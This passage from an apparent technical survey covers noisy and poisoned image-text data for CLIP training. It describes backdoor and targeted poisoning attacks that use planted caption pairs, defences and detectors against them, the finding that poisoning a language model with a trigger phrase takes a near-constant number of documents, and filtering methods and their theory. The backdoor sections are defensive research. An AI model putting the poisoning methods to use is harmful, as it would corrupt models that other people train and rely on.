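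A similarity filter can't be expected to catch a planted pair whose caption is true. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to photos of bananas that are already captioned as bananas. Each caption describes its image correctly, so these pairs count as clean in the clean fraction η. But the model can still learn to associate the trigger with "banana" and then classify a picture of a bus as a banana when the trigger is added. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) planted 1,500 such pairs in Conceptual Captions, and the backdoor worked on 84% of test images. A detector that looks for pairs with unusually low training loss found only three of the 1,500, compared with between 54% and 65% of planted pairs when the captions were false.

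### Defences during and after training

RoCLIP, Yang and colleagues' defence, breaks the link between an image and its recorded caption. Every few passes through the data, it pairs each image with the most similar caption in a random pool. A normal photo of a deer usually gets another caption about deer, but a deer photo with a planted truck caption rarely gets another caption about trucks. Planted pairs grow similar more slowly than clean ones, so early in training the model has not yet moved the photo close to truck captions.

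In *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman introduced a successor, SafeCLIP. It first trains the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on texts alone, which groups similar items without training the model on any false pairs. After one cautious pass over the pairs, it marks those with high image-text similarity as safe. It then trains the model to match images with texts using only the safe pairs, and uses the rest to keep training each encoder separately. The safe set grows by one percentage point per pass.

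CleanCLIP repairs a finished model by tuning it on 100,000 clean pairs. It combines the usual contrastive loss with separate training on images and on texts. The separate training is needed because tuning on the same pairs with the contrastive loss alone left the backdoor working on 99.8% of images.

| Defence | Attack | Success without defence (%) | Success with defence (%) | Effect on zero-shot accuracy |
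|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP | Targeted | 93.8 | 12.5 | ImageNet: 9.6% to 6.6% |
| SafeCLIP | Targeted | 93.8 | 0 | Up 0.9 points on average over ten datasets |
| CleanCLIP | Backdoor (patch) | 99.9 | 10.5 | ImageNet: 19.1% to 18.1% |

The targeted results come from only 16 images, so 12.5% means two successes. RoCLIP's developers first described its zero-shot accuracy as similar to that of ordinary CLIP, although it lost almost a third of its accuracy on ImageNet. Their later paper, which used a stronger setting, reports an average loss of nearly ten points.

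SafeCLIP keeps its accuracy but needs extra training. Each of its five warm-up passes takes about as long as a normal one, and sorting the pairs again adds about a tenth to the time of each later pass. Its largest test used 3 million pairs and 48 passes. If a developer makes only a few passes over billions of pairs, the safe set would have little time to grow.

CleanCLIP requires data that the user can trust, but not the original training set. Bansal and colleagues also planted a backdoor in OpenAI's CLIP and then applied CleanCLIP, which cut the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 17%. Zero-shot accuracy ended at 57%, compared with 59.6% for the original model. Users who need only a classifier for one task can do better by tuning the image encoder on correctly labelled images. Tuning on 50,000 ImageNet photos cut the success rates of four different backdoors to 0.2% or less.

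These results depend heavily on the attack. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested all three defences against more carefully chosen false captions, and targeted poisoning still succeeded in 64% to 75% of cases on Conceptual Captions data. SafeCLIP did best, but attacks on it succeeded far more often than the 0% its developers had measured.

### Finding planted pairs and backdoored models

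Huang and colleagues tried to remove planted pairs before the final training run. They first train a model on the suspect data and compute each image's features. Planted images tend to lie far from ordinary ones, in sparsely filled regions. A simple score for an image *q* compares its surroundings with those of its neighbours:

$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

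Here *N*ₖ(*q*) contains the *k* images nearest to *q*, and *d*ₖ is the distance from an image to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. If that distance is 0.6 for *q* and 0.3 for each of its neighbours, the score is 2. An image in an evenly filled region scores about 1. The method compares images within random batches. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 1,024 contains about 0.1 planted pairs on average, so a planted image rarely has another one nearby to make it look normal.

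Using a refined version of this score, they removed the most unusual 10% of Conceptual Captions and trained a new model on the rest. The success rate of most backdoors fell below 1%, with little change in ordinary accuracy. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, this discards roughly a thousand clean pairs for every planted one, but many of the clean pairs are useless anyway, such as notices that an image is no longer available. Scoring the dataset took 15 minutes on four GPUs, but the method also requires training twice, at about 100 GPU-hours per run.

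Planted pairs with true captions were harder to find. Such a pair scored higher than a random clean pair 97% of the time with a ResNet-50, but only about 71% with a ViT-B/16. Huang and colleagues suggest using a ResNet-50 to clean the data, whatever model the developer trains afterwards.

Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't inspect its training data. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) describes a way to check the model itself by trying to reconstruct a trigger from unrelated images. Averaged over ten datasets, the reconstructed triggers worked 95% of the time with 1,000 images and 60% of the time with 100. The method clearly separated clean models from backdoored ones where other methods failed. However, it is designed for CLIP models adapted by prompt tuning, which adjusts the text prompts rather than the whole network, so it may not work as well on backdoors from web data.

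### Does a larger dataset dilute the attack?

Larger datasets would be safer if an attack required a fixed share of the data, because the attacker would need more false pairs, but not if it required a fixed number.

The small image-text experiments mostly suggest that a backdoor needs a fixed number of planted pairs, whatever the size of the dataset. Carlini and Terzis planted 300 pairs in datasets of 50,000 to 3 million and found the backdoor about equally strong in all of them. With 75 planted pairs, it weakened in datasets larger than a million. Bansal and colleagues planted 1,500 pairs in datasets of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 million, and the backdoor worked on about 99% or more of images each time. However, a success rate this close to 100% would hide a moderate effect of dilution.

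Results at larger scale are harder to interpret. The simulated attack on LAION-400M used 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, and had a success rate of 60%. The attack on Conceptual Captions used three pairs, or 0.0001% of the data, and had a success rate of 40%. The shares are roughly similar, but the LAION attack used more than 300 times as many examples. However, it left the captions unchanged, and fewer images might have been enough, so the comparison doesn't show whether the number or the share matters more.

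The best evidence that poisoning takes a roughly fixed number of examples, regardless of the size of the training set, comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. They planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although these made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Doubling or halving the amount of clean text for the smaller models made little difference. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

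Souly and colleagues did not test image-text models, whose contrastive loss works differently. Results for chat-style vision-language models can't replace such a test, because they concern fine-tuning. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) reports that image triggers worked poorly on one such model, LLaVA-1.5, when they affected 1% of its tuning data, but became reliable at about 5%. Tuning sets are usually far smaller than pre-training sets, so we can infer little from these percentages about the number of pairs an attacker would need on the web.

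If the number of planted pairs needed to attack CLIP stays fixed at full scale, the noise rate can't measure this risk. Three hundred planted pairs would be about 0.000005% of LAION-5B, far too few to affect any estimate of its clean fraction.

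## How are bad pairs found and removed?

Ordinary bad pairs are far more common than planted ones, and removing them can make a large difference to a model's accuracy, but they are hard to recognise. Developers rely on signs that are quick to compute, but filtering by any one of them misses some kinds of noise and removes some good pairs.

### How DataComp compares filters

If one team trains a bigger model than another, or trains it for longer, its dataset will look better than it is. *DataComp* avoids this by having every team start from the same pool of pairs, choose which to keep, and train a CLIP model using the same code and the same amount of computation. A standard script then tests the model on 38 tasks without further training. The tasks include classifying images from ImageNet and six shifted versions of it, classifying satellite images and tumour tissue, and matching photos with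 captions.

The pool, CommonPool, is much closer to the raw web than LAION. Its makers extracted about 88 billion candidate pairs from Common Crawl, tried to download 40 billion of the images and obtained 16.8 billion. They removed unsafe content (about 19%) and near-duplicates of test images, then drew 12.8 billion pairs at random from the rest. They did not check whether the text matched the image.

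Teams can work with pools of 12.8 million, 128 million, 1.28 billion or 12.8 billion pairs, known as small, medium, large and xlarge. The number of training examples seen always equals the size of the pool, so a team that keeps every pair trains on each one once, while a team that keeps a quarter of them trains on each one four times. Filtering therefore helps only if repeating good pairs is better than training on fresh pairs of average quality.

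One training run takes about four GPU-hours at the small scale and about 40,000 at the largest, so most research groups use the small and medium pools. Filters that do well on one pool usually do well on the others, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. The benchmark doesn't count the computation used to score pairs.

### Rules and duplicate removal

The cheapest filters are fixed rules. DataComp's basic filter keeps a pair if

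- the caption is in English and has more than two words and more than five characters,
- the image's shorter side is over 200 pixels,
- and its longer side is less than three times the shorter one.

These rules keep 30 million of the medium pool's 128 million pairs. They raise accuracy on ImageNet from 17.6% to 22.6%, and the average over all 38 tasks from 25.8% to 28.5%. Part of this gain may have little to do with removing bad captions, since a French caption can be accurate but doesn't help much on tests that use English class names.

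Some developers also remove text that appears with many different images, as ALIGN's developers did. Developers still use such rules. *TuringViT* (2026), which describes an image encoder from the carmaker Xpeng, reports first discarding images that are tiny, badly blurred, oddly shaped or almost without texture.

Exact copies are easy to remove because their files or web addresses are identical. Finding near-copies, such as a resized photo, requires a trained model that gives similar images similar vectors. *DataComp* mentions one such method, SemDeDup, which groups images by their vectors and removes near-copies within each group. This saves training time and reduces false negatives, but it doesn't improve the captions. If two copies of a photo have different captions, a method that compares only the images may well keep the worse one.

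None of these methods compares the text with the image, so a photograph of a castle paired with a well-written sentence about a potted plant passes every rule.

### The CLIP score

The usual method is to compute each pair's CLIP score with an existing model and remove pairs that score below a threshold, as LAION did. Here are five invented pairs, with a threshold of 0.28.

| Image | Caption | CLIP score | Kept? | Score with printed text masked | Kept after masking? |
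|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | "brown dog running on the beach" | 0.34 | Yes | 0.34 | Yes |
| Birds over a lake | "from bridge near my house" | 0.19 | No | 0.19 | No |
| Castle | "potted plant on some rocks" | 0.08 | No | 0.08 | No |
| Plain blue book cover with a title | "Learn Spanish in 30 Days" | 0.37 | Yes | 0.14 | No |
| Wine bottle with a printed label | "vintage wine" | 0.35 | Yes | 0.30 | Yes |

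The filter removes the vague caption and the mismatched one. But the book cover gets the highest score, even though nothing in the picture except the printed words relates to Spanish, because CLIP models can recognize text in images and the caption is printed on the cover.

A developer can keep a fixed share of the pairs instead of setting a fixed threshold. In *DataComp*, the best share was about 30% when one of OpenAI's larger CLIP models scored the pairs. The next table compares models trained on that 30% with models trained on the whole pool. All figures are percentages.

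| Pool | ImageNet, whole pool | ImageNet, top 30% | Six shifted sets, whole pool | Six shifted sets, top 30% | All 38 tasks, whole pool | All 38 tasks, top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 2.5 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 13.2 | 17.3 |
| 128 million | 17.6 | 27.3 | 15.2 | 23.0 | 25.8 | 32.8 |
| 1.28 billion | 45.9 | 57.8 | 37.8 | 47.4 | 43.7 | 52.9 |
| 12.8 billion | 72.3 | 76.4 | 61.2 | 65.5 | 62.1 | 65.0 |

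The selected 30% gave the best results at every scale, on both ordinary and shifted images. Random subsets of the pool never beat the whole pool, and small ones did much worse, so the gain must come from which pairs the filter kept rather than from repetition.

With the largest pool, filtering added 4.1 points on ImageNet and 4.3 points on the shifted sets. Because both rose together, these figures alone don't show a gain in effective robustness.

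The filter also seems to matter more than the crawl. DataComp applied LAION's filtering rule to its own pool and trained a model on 130 million of the resulting pairs. That model scored 55.3% on ImageNet, compared with 55.7% for one trained on the same number of pairs from LAION.

Another weakness of the score is that some captions are so general that they fit many images moderately well. The newer NegCLIPLoss adjusts a pair's score for how similar its image and caption are to others in the same batch. In *Filter Like You Test*, Shechter and Carmon (2025) tested a version that also favours images similar to ImageNet's. A model trained on the pairs it selected from the medium pool reached 33.3% accuracy on ImageNet. *TuringViT* uses a related score to choose among several machine-written captions for each image. Xpeng reports that its encoder beats SigLIP2, a leading open model, with a tenth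 of the data, but it also changed the network and the training method, so the result can't be attributed to the filter alone.

### Masking text that is printed in the image

Maini and colleagues designed T-MARS to catch pairs like the book cover. It has three steps:

1. A text detector finds the areas of the image that contain writing.
2. The program fills those areas with the average colour of the pixels around them.
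3. A CLIP model scores the masked image against the original caption, and the filter removes pairs with low scores.

In the last two columns of the table of invented pairs, the book cover's score falls to 0.14 and the filter removes it, while the wine bottle is still recognizable after masking and stays. The model then trains on the original images, not the masked ones. Because the detector only has to find text, not read it, T-MARS needs about a tenth of the compute of filters that compare the printed words with the caption.

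Maini and colleagues tested T-MARS on the 500 LAION pairs they had sorted by hand, removing the half with the lowest scores. This removed 95 of the 103 pairs in which printed text was the only link between image and caption, but also 76 of the 234 useful pairs that matched visually and had no printed text.

Models trained on a sample of 64 million LAION pairs reached 26.3% accuracy on ImageNet. Removing half of the pairs by ordinary CLIP score lowered accuracy slightly, to 25.7%, presumably because LAION had already been filtered by CLIP score. Removing half by T-MARS instead raised accuracy to 32.5%. On DataComp's medium pool, T-MARS reached 33.0%, compared with 27.3% for keeping the top 30% of pairs by CLIP score.

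To estimate how much each kind of pair helps or hurts, they also added batches of one kind at a time to 180,000 captioned ImageNet photos and measured the change in accuracy on ten classes. Pairs that matched visually helped about equally whether or not the image also contained text. Removing one bad pair helped about as much as adding three good ones. That ratio comes from a small dataset and may not hold for billions of pairs.

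### Selecting by subject

Some methods choose pairs by subject. *DataComp* tested one that sorts the pool's images into 100,000 groups of similar pictures, finds the group closest to each ImageNet training image, and keeps only those groups. This method can't detect wrong captions, so it works best together with the CLIP score. The dataset DataComp-1B consists of the 1.4 billion pairs, out of 12.8 billion, that passed both filters. A model trained on it reached 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's CLIP with the same network and amount of training.

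Selecting images that resemble ImageNet favours ImageNet tests. With the large pool, the model trained on data from the image-based filter alone scored 57.2% on ImageNet and 45.4% on the shifted sets. A simpler filter, which kept pairs whose captions contained an ImageNet class name, gave 56.1% and 46.5%. The model trained with the image-based filter therefore had lower effective robustness. The medium pool showed the same pattern, with a smaller difference.

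MetaCLIP, which *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2023) introduced, aims for a wide range of subjects instead. It reconstructs OpenAI's selection of CLIP's training data, treating the 500,000 queries as concepts and keeping the cap of 20,000 pairs for each. The procedure uses only the captions:

```
for each concept e in the list:
    n(e)    = number of pairs whose caption contains e
    keep(e) = min(1, 20,000 / n(e))

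for each pair:
    for each concept e in its caption:
        with probability keep(e), keep the pair and move on to the next pair
    if none of its concepts selected the pair, discard it
```

Suppose "dog" appears in two million captions and "axolotl" in 5,000. A caption that mentions only dogs has a 1% chance of staying, while any caption that mentions an axolotl is certain to stay. A caption with two concepts as common as "dog" has about a 2% chance of staying (1 − 0.99²).

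The matching step keeps about half of all English pairs. It removes dates and many other useless strings without a separate rule for each, because they contain none of the concepts. The cap then cuts the very common concepts' share of matches from about 95% to 56%. *Demystifying CLIP Data* reports 5.6 billion matches between captions and concepts, of which 5.35 billion belong to 16,000 very common concepts. Capping those concepts at 20,000 matches each leaves about 320 million, alongside 250 million for all the rarer concepts.

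With 400 million pairs chosen this way, a mid-sized model reached 70.8% on ImageNet, against 68.3% for a model trained on OpenAI's data. *Demystifying CLIP Data* finds balancing as important as matching. But the method never compares an image with its text, so it would keep the same captions even if they were swapped between pairs. Its success is therefore more evidence for the value of variety than for that of removing mismatched pairs.

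Developers still use the balancing step. *SynthCLIP* (2024) applies it to machine-written captions. *MicroCLIP* (2026), a model for microscope images, uses the same formula with a cap of 5,000 for each combination of cell line and cell structure.

### A good classifier can be a poor filter

Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) found in *Data Filtering Networks* that a better CLIP model is not necessarily a better filter. They used a range of CLIP models to filter DataComp's medium pool and trained a new model on each selection. The filtering models' accuracy on ImageNet did not predict the accuracy of the models trained on their selections. One filter was as good as OpenAI's CLIP even though its ImageNet accuracy was 30% lower.

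The quality of the filter's training data mattered much more. In another experiment, they trained filters on sets of 10 million pairs, starting with a set taken entirely from Conceptual 12M and then replacing more and more of it with unfiltered web pairs. The filters' own ImageNet accuracy fell gradually, but their skill at filtering dropped as soon as the set contained even a small share of unfiltered pairs. After that, their selections were only slightly better than no filtering.

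A model trained on noisy data can classify images well and still be a poor filter, probably because a filter has to give bad pairs low scores. The model has learned to match images with product codes and file names that appeared with them in training, so it may not give such pairs low scores. It can still distinguish a dog from a truck because classification depends only on which class name scores highest.

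They also tried other kinds of filter, such as a classifier trained to distinguish Conceptual 12M from ordinary web data. The best of these gave 26.6% on ImageNet, compared with 28.9% for a CLIP filter trained only on Conceptual 12M. OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size, trained on 400 million pairs, gave about the same result, 28.5%.

Data Filtering Networks built its best filter by training OpenAI's CLIP model further on 357 million pairs with human-checked captions, then tuning it on COCO, ImageNet and another set of captioned photos. The 15% of DataComp's largest pool that this filter scored highest became a dataset called DFN-2B. A model trained on DFN-2B reached 81.4% on ImageNet and 68.8% on the shifted test sets, which was 2.2 and 0.9 points higher than with DataComp-1B.

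Adding the 357 million checked pairs to DFN-2B brought no further gain on ImageNet, where accuracy was 81.3% with them and 81.4% without. When Fang, Jose and colleagues added the same pairs to a dataset filtered by an ordinary OpenAI model, accuracy was only 77.4%. A developer with a limited supply of clean pairs may therefore do better to train a filter on them than to mix them into the final dataset.

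Adding ImageNet's training images directly to a dataset greatly improved accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 but didn't help on ObjectNet, sketches or artistic renditions. Using the images to tune the filter instead improved accuracy on ImageNet and all five shifted sets tested. The filter could select images related to ImageNet's classes from the web, which has a wider range of styles.

The best filter depended on private data and reached 37.1% on the medium pool. A simpler version that used only public data reached 30.7%.

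### Learning from test results

All these filters use a stand-in for usefulness, such as similarity or subject. Shechter and Carmon tried to learn usefulness directly. Their method, Filter Like You Test (FLYT), trains a scoring model by checking whether the pairs it scores highly improve a second CLIP model's performance on a chosen task.

In each step, the scoring model gives every pair in a batch a score *s*, and a softmax turns the scores into weights *w*. The second model, with parameters *θ*, takes one training step in which pairs with larger weights count for more. The program then measures this model's loss on labelled ImageNet training images and adjusts the scoring model's parameters, *φ*, to reduce it:

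$$w = \text{softmax}(s_\varphi), \qquad \theta' = \theta - a\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{web}}(\theta, w), \qquad \varphi' = \varphi - b\,\nabla_\varphi L_{\text{ImageNet}}(\theta')$$

Here *a* and *b* are step sizes, and the formula shows the simplest kind of update. The last part works because *θ′* depends on the weights, which depend on *φ*. A pair's score goes down if giving it more weight would have made the model worse at ImageNet.

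FLYT alone reached 31.6% on ImageNet with the medium pool, less than T-MARS had reached in 2023. It was more useful for combining filters. A version called M-FLYT learned how much weight to give each of 12 existing scores, including FLYT's own, and reached 35.9%.

Shechter and Carmon then changed how they drew pairs, using a method they call Soft Cap Sampling. Most filters keep about the top 20% of pairs and repeat each one equally often. Soft Cap Sampling draws the best pairs more often but subtracts a penalty from a pair's score each time it draws one. With a penalty of 0.15, each draw multiplies the pair's relative chance of another draw by e^−0.15, or about 0.86. Some pairs appeared 56 times in the final training data. The new sampling method raised ImageNet accuracy to 40.1%.

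Older records on the medium pool are now history, although they still appear in many papers as the methods to beat.

| Filter | ImageNet (%) | Six shifted sets (%) | All 38 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 15.2 | 25.8 |
| Basic rules | 22.6 | 19.3 | 28.5 |
| CLIP score, top 30% | 27.3 | 23.0 | 32.8 |
| CLIP score plus similarity to ImageNet | 29.7 | 23.9 | 32.8 |
| T-MARS (2023) | 33.0 | 27.0 | 36.1 |
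| Data Filtering Networks (2023) | 37.1 | 29.8 | 37.3 |
| Data Filtering Networks plus two other filters (2024) | 38.1 | 31.0 | 37.8 |
| M-FLYT with Soft Cap Sampling (2025) | 40.1 | 31.1 | 37.5 |

The last two rows come from a slightly smaller pool because about 9 million of the images were no longer available. DFN-2B has since overtaken DataComp-1B's 79.2% on the largest pool.

Since T-MARS, scores have risen by 7.1 points on ImageNet but by only 1.4 on average over all 38 tasks. Soft Cap Sampling added 4.2 points on ImageNet but only 0.4 to the average, and it lowered scores for matching photos with captions. The leading methods all use ImageNet's training images in some way, so they are probably improving faster at choosing data for ImageNet than at finding good pairs in general.

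### Models that filter their own data

The strongest filters so far depend on a model that someone else has already trained, often on private data. Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, let a model filter its own training data instead:

1. Train a new CLIP model on the whole dataset for a while.
2. Use it to score every pair, and mark the top 30% as probably clean.
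3. Continue training on a mixture in which the marked pairs have twice the usual weight.
4. Repeat the scoring and training with the improved model.

The method never removes a pair permanently, because a model early in training can't distinguish a mismatched caption from an accurate one that it hasn't yet learned. Keeping every pair in the mixture gives the model a chance to learn the difficult ones and mark them in a later round.

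They tested this on 11.5 million pairs from DataComp's small pool and trained for eight times as long as the benchmark normally allows.

| Training data | ImageNet (%) | Six shifted sets (%) | All 38 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 9.0 | 8.2 | 19.0 |
| Only the top 30% by OpenAI's CLIP | 7.3 | 7.2 | 17.3 |
| All pairs, with OpenAI's top 30% added again | 9.8 | 9.1 | 19.6 |
| Self-filtering | 9.6 | 8.7 | 19.2 |
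| New model trained on self-filtering's final mixture | 9.9 | 9.3 | 19.7 |

Self-filtering produced a mixture about as good as the one from OpenAI's much stronger model. The differences on ImageNet are clear, since repeated runs varied by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. The averages varied by about one point between runs, so most of the differences in the last column could be chance. The second row gives reason for caution about the DataComp result, because the selected 30% did worse than the whole dataset once training went on for long enough. The right strictness for a filter evidently depends on how long the model will train.

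The method relies on a model becoming a better filter as it learns. This seems to contradict the findings of Fang, Jose and colleagues. To test it, Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained four models in turn, each on the 30% of pairs that the previous one scored highest. The models' average scores rose from 13.5% to 14.6%, 15.4% and then 15.6%. Filtering with OpenAI's CLIP instead gave 15.8%.

The two findings are compatible. Fang, Jose and colleagues compared models trained on different data, so a more accurate model may have learned from noisier pairs. Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared successive models trained on data from the same pool. Their first filter, trained on unfiltered pairs, helped only a little, which fits the earlier result. The later filters were trained on cleaner data.

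However, training a series of new models is wasteful. A single model trained on all the pairs for as long as the four models together scored 18.4%. Self-filtering therefore keeps training the same model. *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Pareek, Oh and Du, 2025) proves for a simplified model that a filter trained on noisy data can still improve the final result.

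### Checking captions phrase by phrase

A caption can get a high CLIP score even if only part of it fits. If a photo shows a dog on a beach, "a dog chasing a red ball on a beach" may score well even though there is no ball. Go, Lee and Choi (2026), in *What Does the Caption Really Say?*, look for such captions by replacing one key word at a time with a made-up word and measuring how far the score drops:

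$$\Delta_j = s(\text{image}, \text{caption}) - s(\text{image}, \text{caption with word } j \text{ replaced})$$

Suppose the full caption scores 0.33. Replacing "dog" with a made-up word lowers the score to 0.24, replacing "beach" lowers it to 0.29, and replacing "ball" leaves it at 0.33. The average drop is about 0.043. A caption whose every part fits the image should have a higher average. Each made-up word has the same number of tokens and the same grammatical form as the word it replaces, so that differences in length or grammar don't affect the result.

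Go and colleagues first used ordinary CLIP scores to keep the best 70% of 2.2 million pairs from Conceptual Captions. In a preliminary test, stricter CLIP-score filtering had not further improved results on SugarCrepe, which tests whether a model prefers the right caption to a slightly altered one. They then ranked the remaining pairs by the average drop and cut them down to half of the original dataset.

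| Training data | ImageNet (%) | SugarCrepe (%) | Relations between objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 7.27 | 57.78 | 37.71 |
| Random half | 7.06 | 57.56 | 39.15 |
| Best half by CLIP score | 7.30 | 57.99 | 38.62 |
| Best half by CLIP score and phrase check | 7.43 | 58.49 | 39.62 |

Go and colleagues emphasise the gain of 1.91 points on relations between objects, such as which one is on top of the other. But training on a random half of the data gave a gain of 1.44 points, so the phrase check may account for less than half a point. The phrase check had the best score in every column, though the margins are small and each figure is the average of only two runs. When they trained with NegCLIP, which adds altered captions as hard negatives, the gain was larger, with accuracy on relations rising from 37.7% to 41.6%, but they report no NegCLIP result for a random half of the data.

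The check also depends on the CLIP model used for scoring. If the model hasn't learned what an axolotl is, replacing the word "axolotl" will barely change the score, even when the photo shows one. Go and colleagues have not yet tested the method on DataComp or compared it directly with T-MARS or Data Filtering Networks.

### AI agents that design filters

People designed all these filters through repeated trial and error, which coding agents can now do too. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents a pool of data, a fixed training program and a set of tests. The agents examined the data, wrote a filter, saw the test scores of a model trained on the filtered data and tried again, usually for ten rounds.

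On DataComp's small pool, the coding agent Claude Code clearly beat the filter that keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores. That filter is the best of DataComp's simple baselines and averages 17.3% over the 38 tasks in DataComp's own results, but a filter designed by people, M-FLYT with Soft Cap Sampling, had already reached 18.5%. The agents also saw their test scores after every round, and Kang and colleagues counted the best round, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the tests.

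Most of the experiments concerned a different task, choosing 10,000 examples from 665,000 for tuning a chat-style vision-language model. Claude Code averaged 33.7%, against 31.9% for random selection and 33.3% for the best published method tested. But the agents searched narrowly. In one ten-round session, an agent tried a new kind of filter in only two rounds, and in most of the others it adjusted how many examples came from each source.

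Giving the agents a list of strategies or a set of research papers did not make them explore more widely. They did so when Kang and colleagues required them to cite a published method in every round, implement it and adapt it. One agent then chose examples that were difficult for the model while removing those that looked like noise. This combined filter beat the published methods while using a tenth as much data. The experiments used models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Stronger models have since replaced these, so current agents may need less guidance.

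## Why does filtering help, and by how much in theory?

Experiments show that discarding pairs can raise accuracy, but they do not show how the gain depends on the fraction of clean pairs, η, which nobody knows precisely for a web dataset. Pareek and colleagues calculated the gain for a version of contrastive pre-training simple enough to solve exactly.

### A model of matched and mismatched pairs

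In the theoretical model, each image is a vector *x* and each text is a vector *x̃*. Each vector comes from a hidden concept, a list of *r* numbers that each follow a standard normal distribution. One number might stand for how dog-like the subject is, and another for how sunny the scene is.

$$x = Uz + \xi, \qquad \tilde{x} = \tilde{U}\tilde{z} + \tilde{\xi}$$

Here *z* is the image's concept and *z̃* is the text's. The fixed matrices *U* and *Ũ* turn these concepts into an image vector and a text vector, and the two *ξ* terms are random noise. In the simplest case, this noise has variance 1/γ in every direction, so a higher γ means less noise. With probability η, the image and text have the same concept (*z̃* = *z*). Otherwise *z̃* is a separate random concept, as when a photo of a dog has a caption about a castle.

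Training should recover the directions in *U* and *Ũ* from *n* such pairs. Pareek and colleagues measure the error using the angles between the learned and true directions. They square the sines of these angles, add the squares and take the square root, so an error of zero means perfect recovery.

### How mismatched pairs weaken the signal

The encoders in this model are linear, meaning that they only multiply and add. The loss is simpler than CLIP's too. It rewards high similarity for recorded pairs and low similarity for all other combinations, without a softmax, and includes a penalty that stops the encoders' numbers from growing forever. With these simplifications, the solution depends on the data only through the average product of image and text vectors:

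$$S \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i\tilde{x}_i^{\top}$$

*S* is a table with a row for each number in the image vector and a column for each number in the text vector. An entry is positive if its two numbers tend to rise and fall together. The best encoders use the *r* strongest directions in the table, which are found by singular value decomposition. Chen and colleagues used the same method to examine the features of noisy models. *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data* (Nakada, Gulluk and colleagues, 2023) showed that, with linear encoders, each training step on CLIP's own loss can also be seen as such a decomposition.

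The image and text in a clean pair share a concept, so their products add up over many pairs. Products from mismatched pairs are as likely to be negative as positive and average to zero, so the expected table is η times what it would be with clean data. But these products are about as large as those from clean pairs, so they still add random error, which shrinks only as 1/√*n*.

Suppose each vector has two numbers, only the first of which carries the concept, and sampling error changes each entry of the table by about 0.01. If all pairs are clean, the first entry is about 1, and the learned direction tilts by about 0.01/1, or 0.6 degrees. If a quarter are clean, the first entry is about 0.25 and the sampling error is still about 0.01. The tilt is now 0.01/0.25, or 2.3 degrees. In general,

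$$\text{error without filtering} \approx \frac{1}{\eta\sqrt{n}}$$

if we ignore factors for the number of dimensions and the strength of the noise. Nakada and colleagues' analysis gives this as an upper bound. Pareek and colleagues added a matching lower bound by constructing cases in which the error really is that large, so a cleverer proof could not remove the 1/η.

### Training, filtering and training again

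The filter in this theory needs no outside model or clean data:

1. Train a first model, the teacher, on half of the pairs.
2. Use the teacher to score the other half, and keep the pairs that score above a threshold.
3. Train a new model, the student, on the pairs that remain.

A perfect filter would leave η*n* clean pairs. Putting these into the formula above, with a clean fraction of 1, gives an error of 1/√(η*n*). Pareek and colleagues prove that with the best threshold, the three-step procedure does at least about as well:

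$$\text{error with filtering} \lesssim \min\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt{\eta n}},\ \frac{r}{\sqrt{n}}\right\}$$

The first term is smaller when η is large. The second starts to determine the bound near η = 1/*r*², and from there the bound falls as 1/√*n* regardless of η.

Suppose a dataset has a million pairs, a quarter of them clean (η = 0.25). The error is 1/(0.25 × 1,000), or 0.004, without filtering and 1/√250,000, or 0.002, with it. Reaching 0.002 without filtering would take four million pairs. As long as the first term applies, filtering reduces the error as much as multiplying the size of the dataset by 1/η.

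These figures ignore constants, including the effect of training the student on only half of the data. With a perfect filter, the student's error would therefore be about 0.0028. Pareek and colleagues split the data to keep the proof simple, but a developer could let the teacher score all the pairs.

### Why filtering can beat a perfect sorter

Filtering can do better than keeping exactly the clean pairs, because some mismatched pairs are still useful. If a photo of a dog on a beach gets the caption of a different dog photo, the pair counts as mismatched in this theoretical model because the two concepts came from separate draws. But the concepts happen to be similar, so training on the pair still teaches something correct. Without filtering, mismatched pairs whose concepts happen to be opposites cancel out this benefit. A filter removes those pairs and keeps the similar ones.

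Clean pairs score *r* on average and mismatched pairs average zero, but scores vary within each group. With *r* = 16 hidden dimensions and almost no noise in the vectors, the standard deviation is about 5.7 for clean pairs and 4 for mismatched ones. A threshold of 8 then keeps about 95% of the clean pairs and 2% of the mismatched ones. If a quarter of the original pairs were clean, about 93% of the pairs that remain are clean.

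After filtering, the error depends on how many pairs are left and how much each one teaches:

$$\text{error} \approx \frac{1}{m\sqrt{nP}}$$

*P* is the share of pairs kept, and *m* is their average score divided by *r*. Without filtering, *P* is 1 and *m* is η, which gives the earlier formula. The next table applies the new formula to a million pairs, assuming that the filter is given the true directions.

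| Pairs kept | Error if 25% are clean | Error if 1% are clean |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.004 | 0.100 |
| Exactly the clean ones | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Scores above 8 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Scores above 0 | 0.002 | 0.007 |

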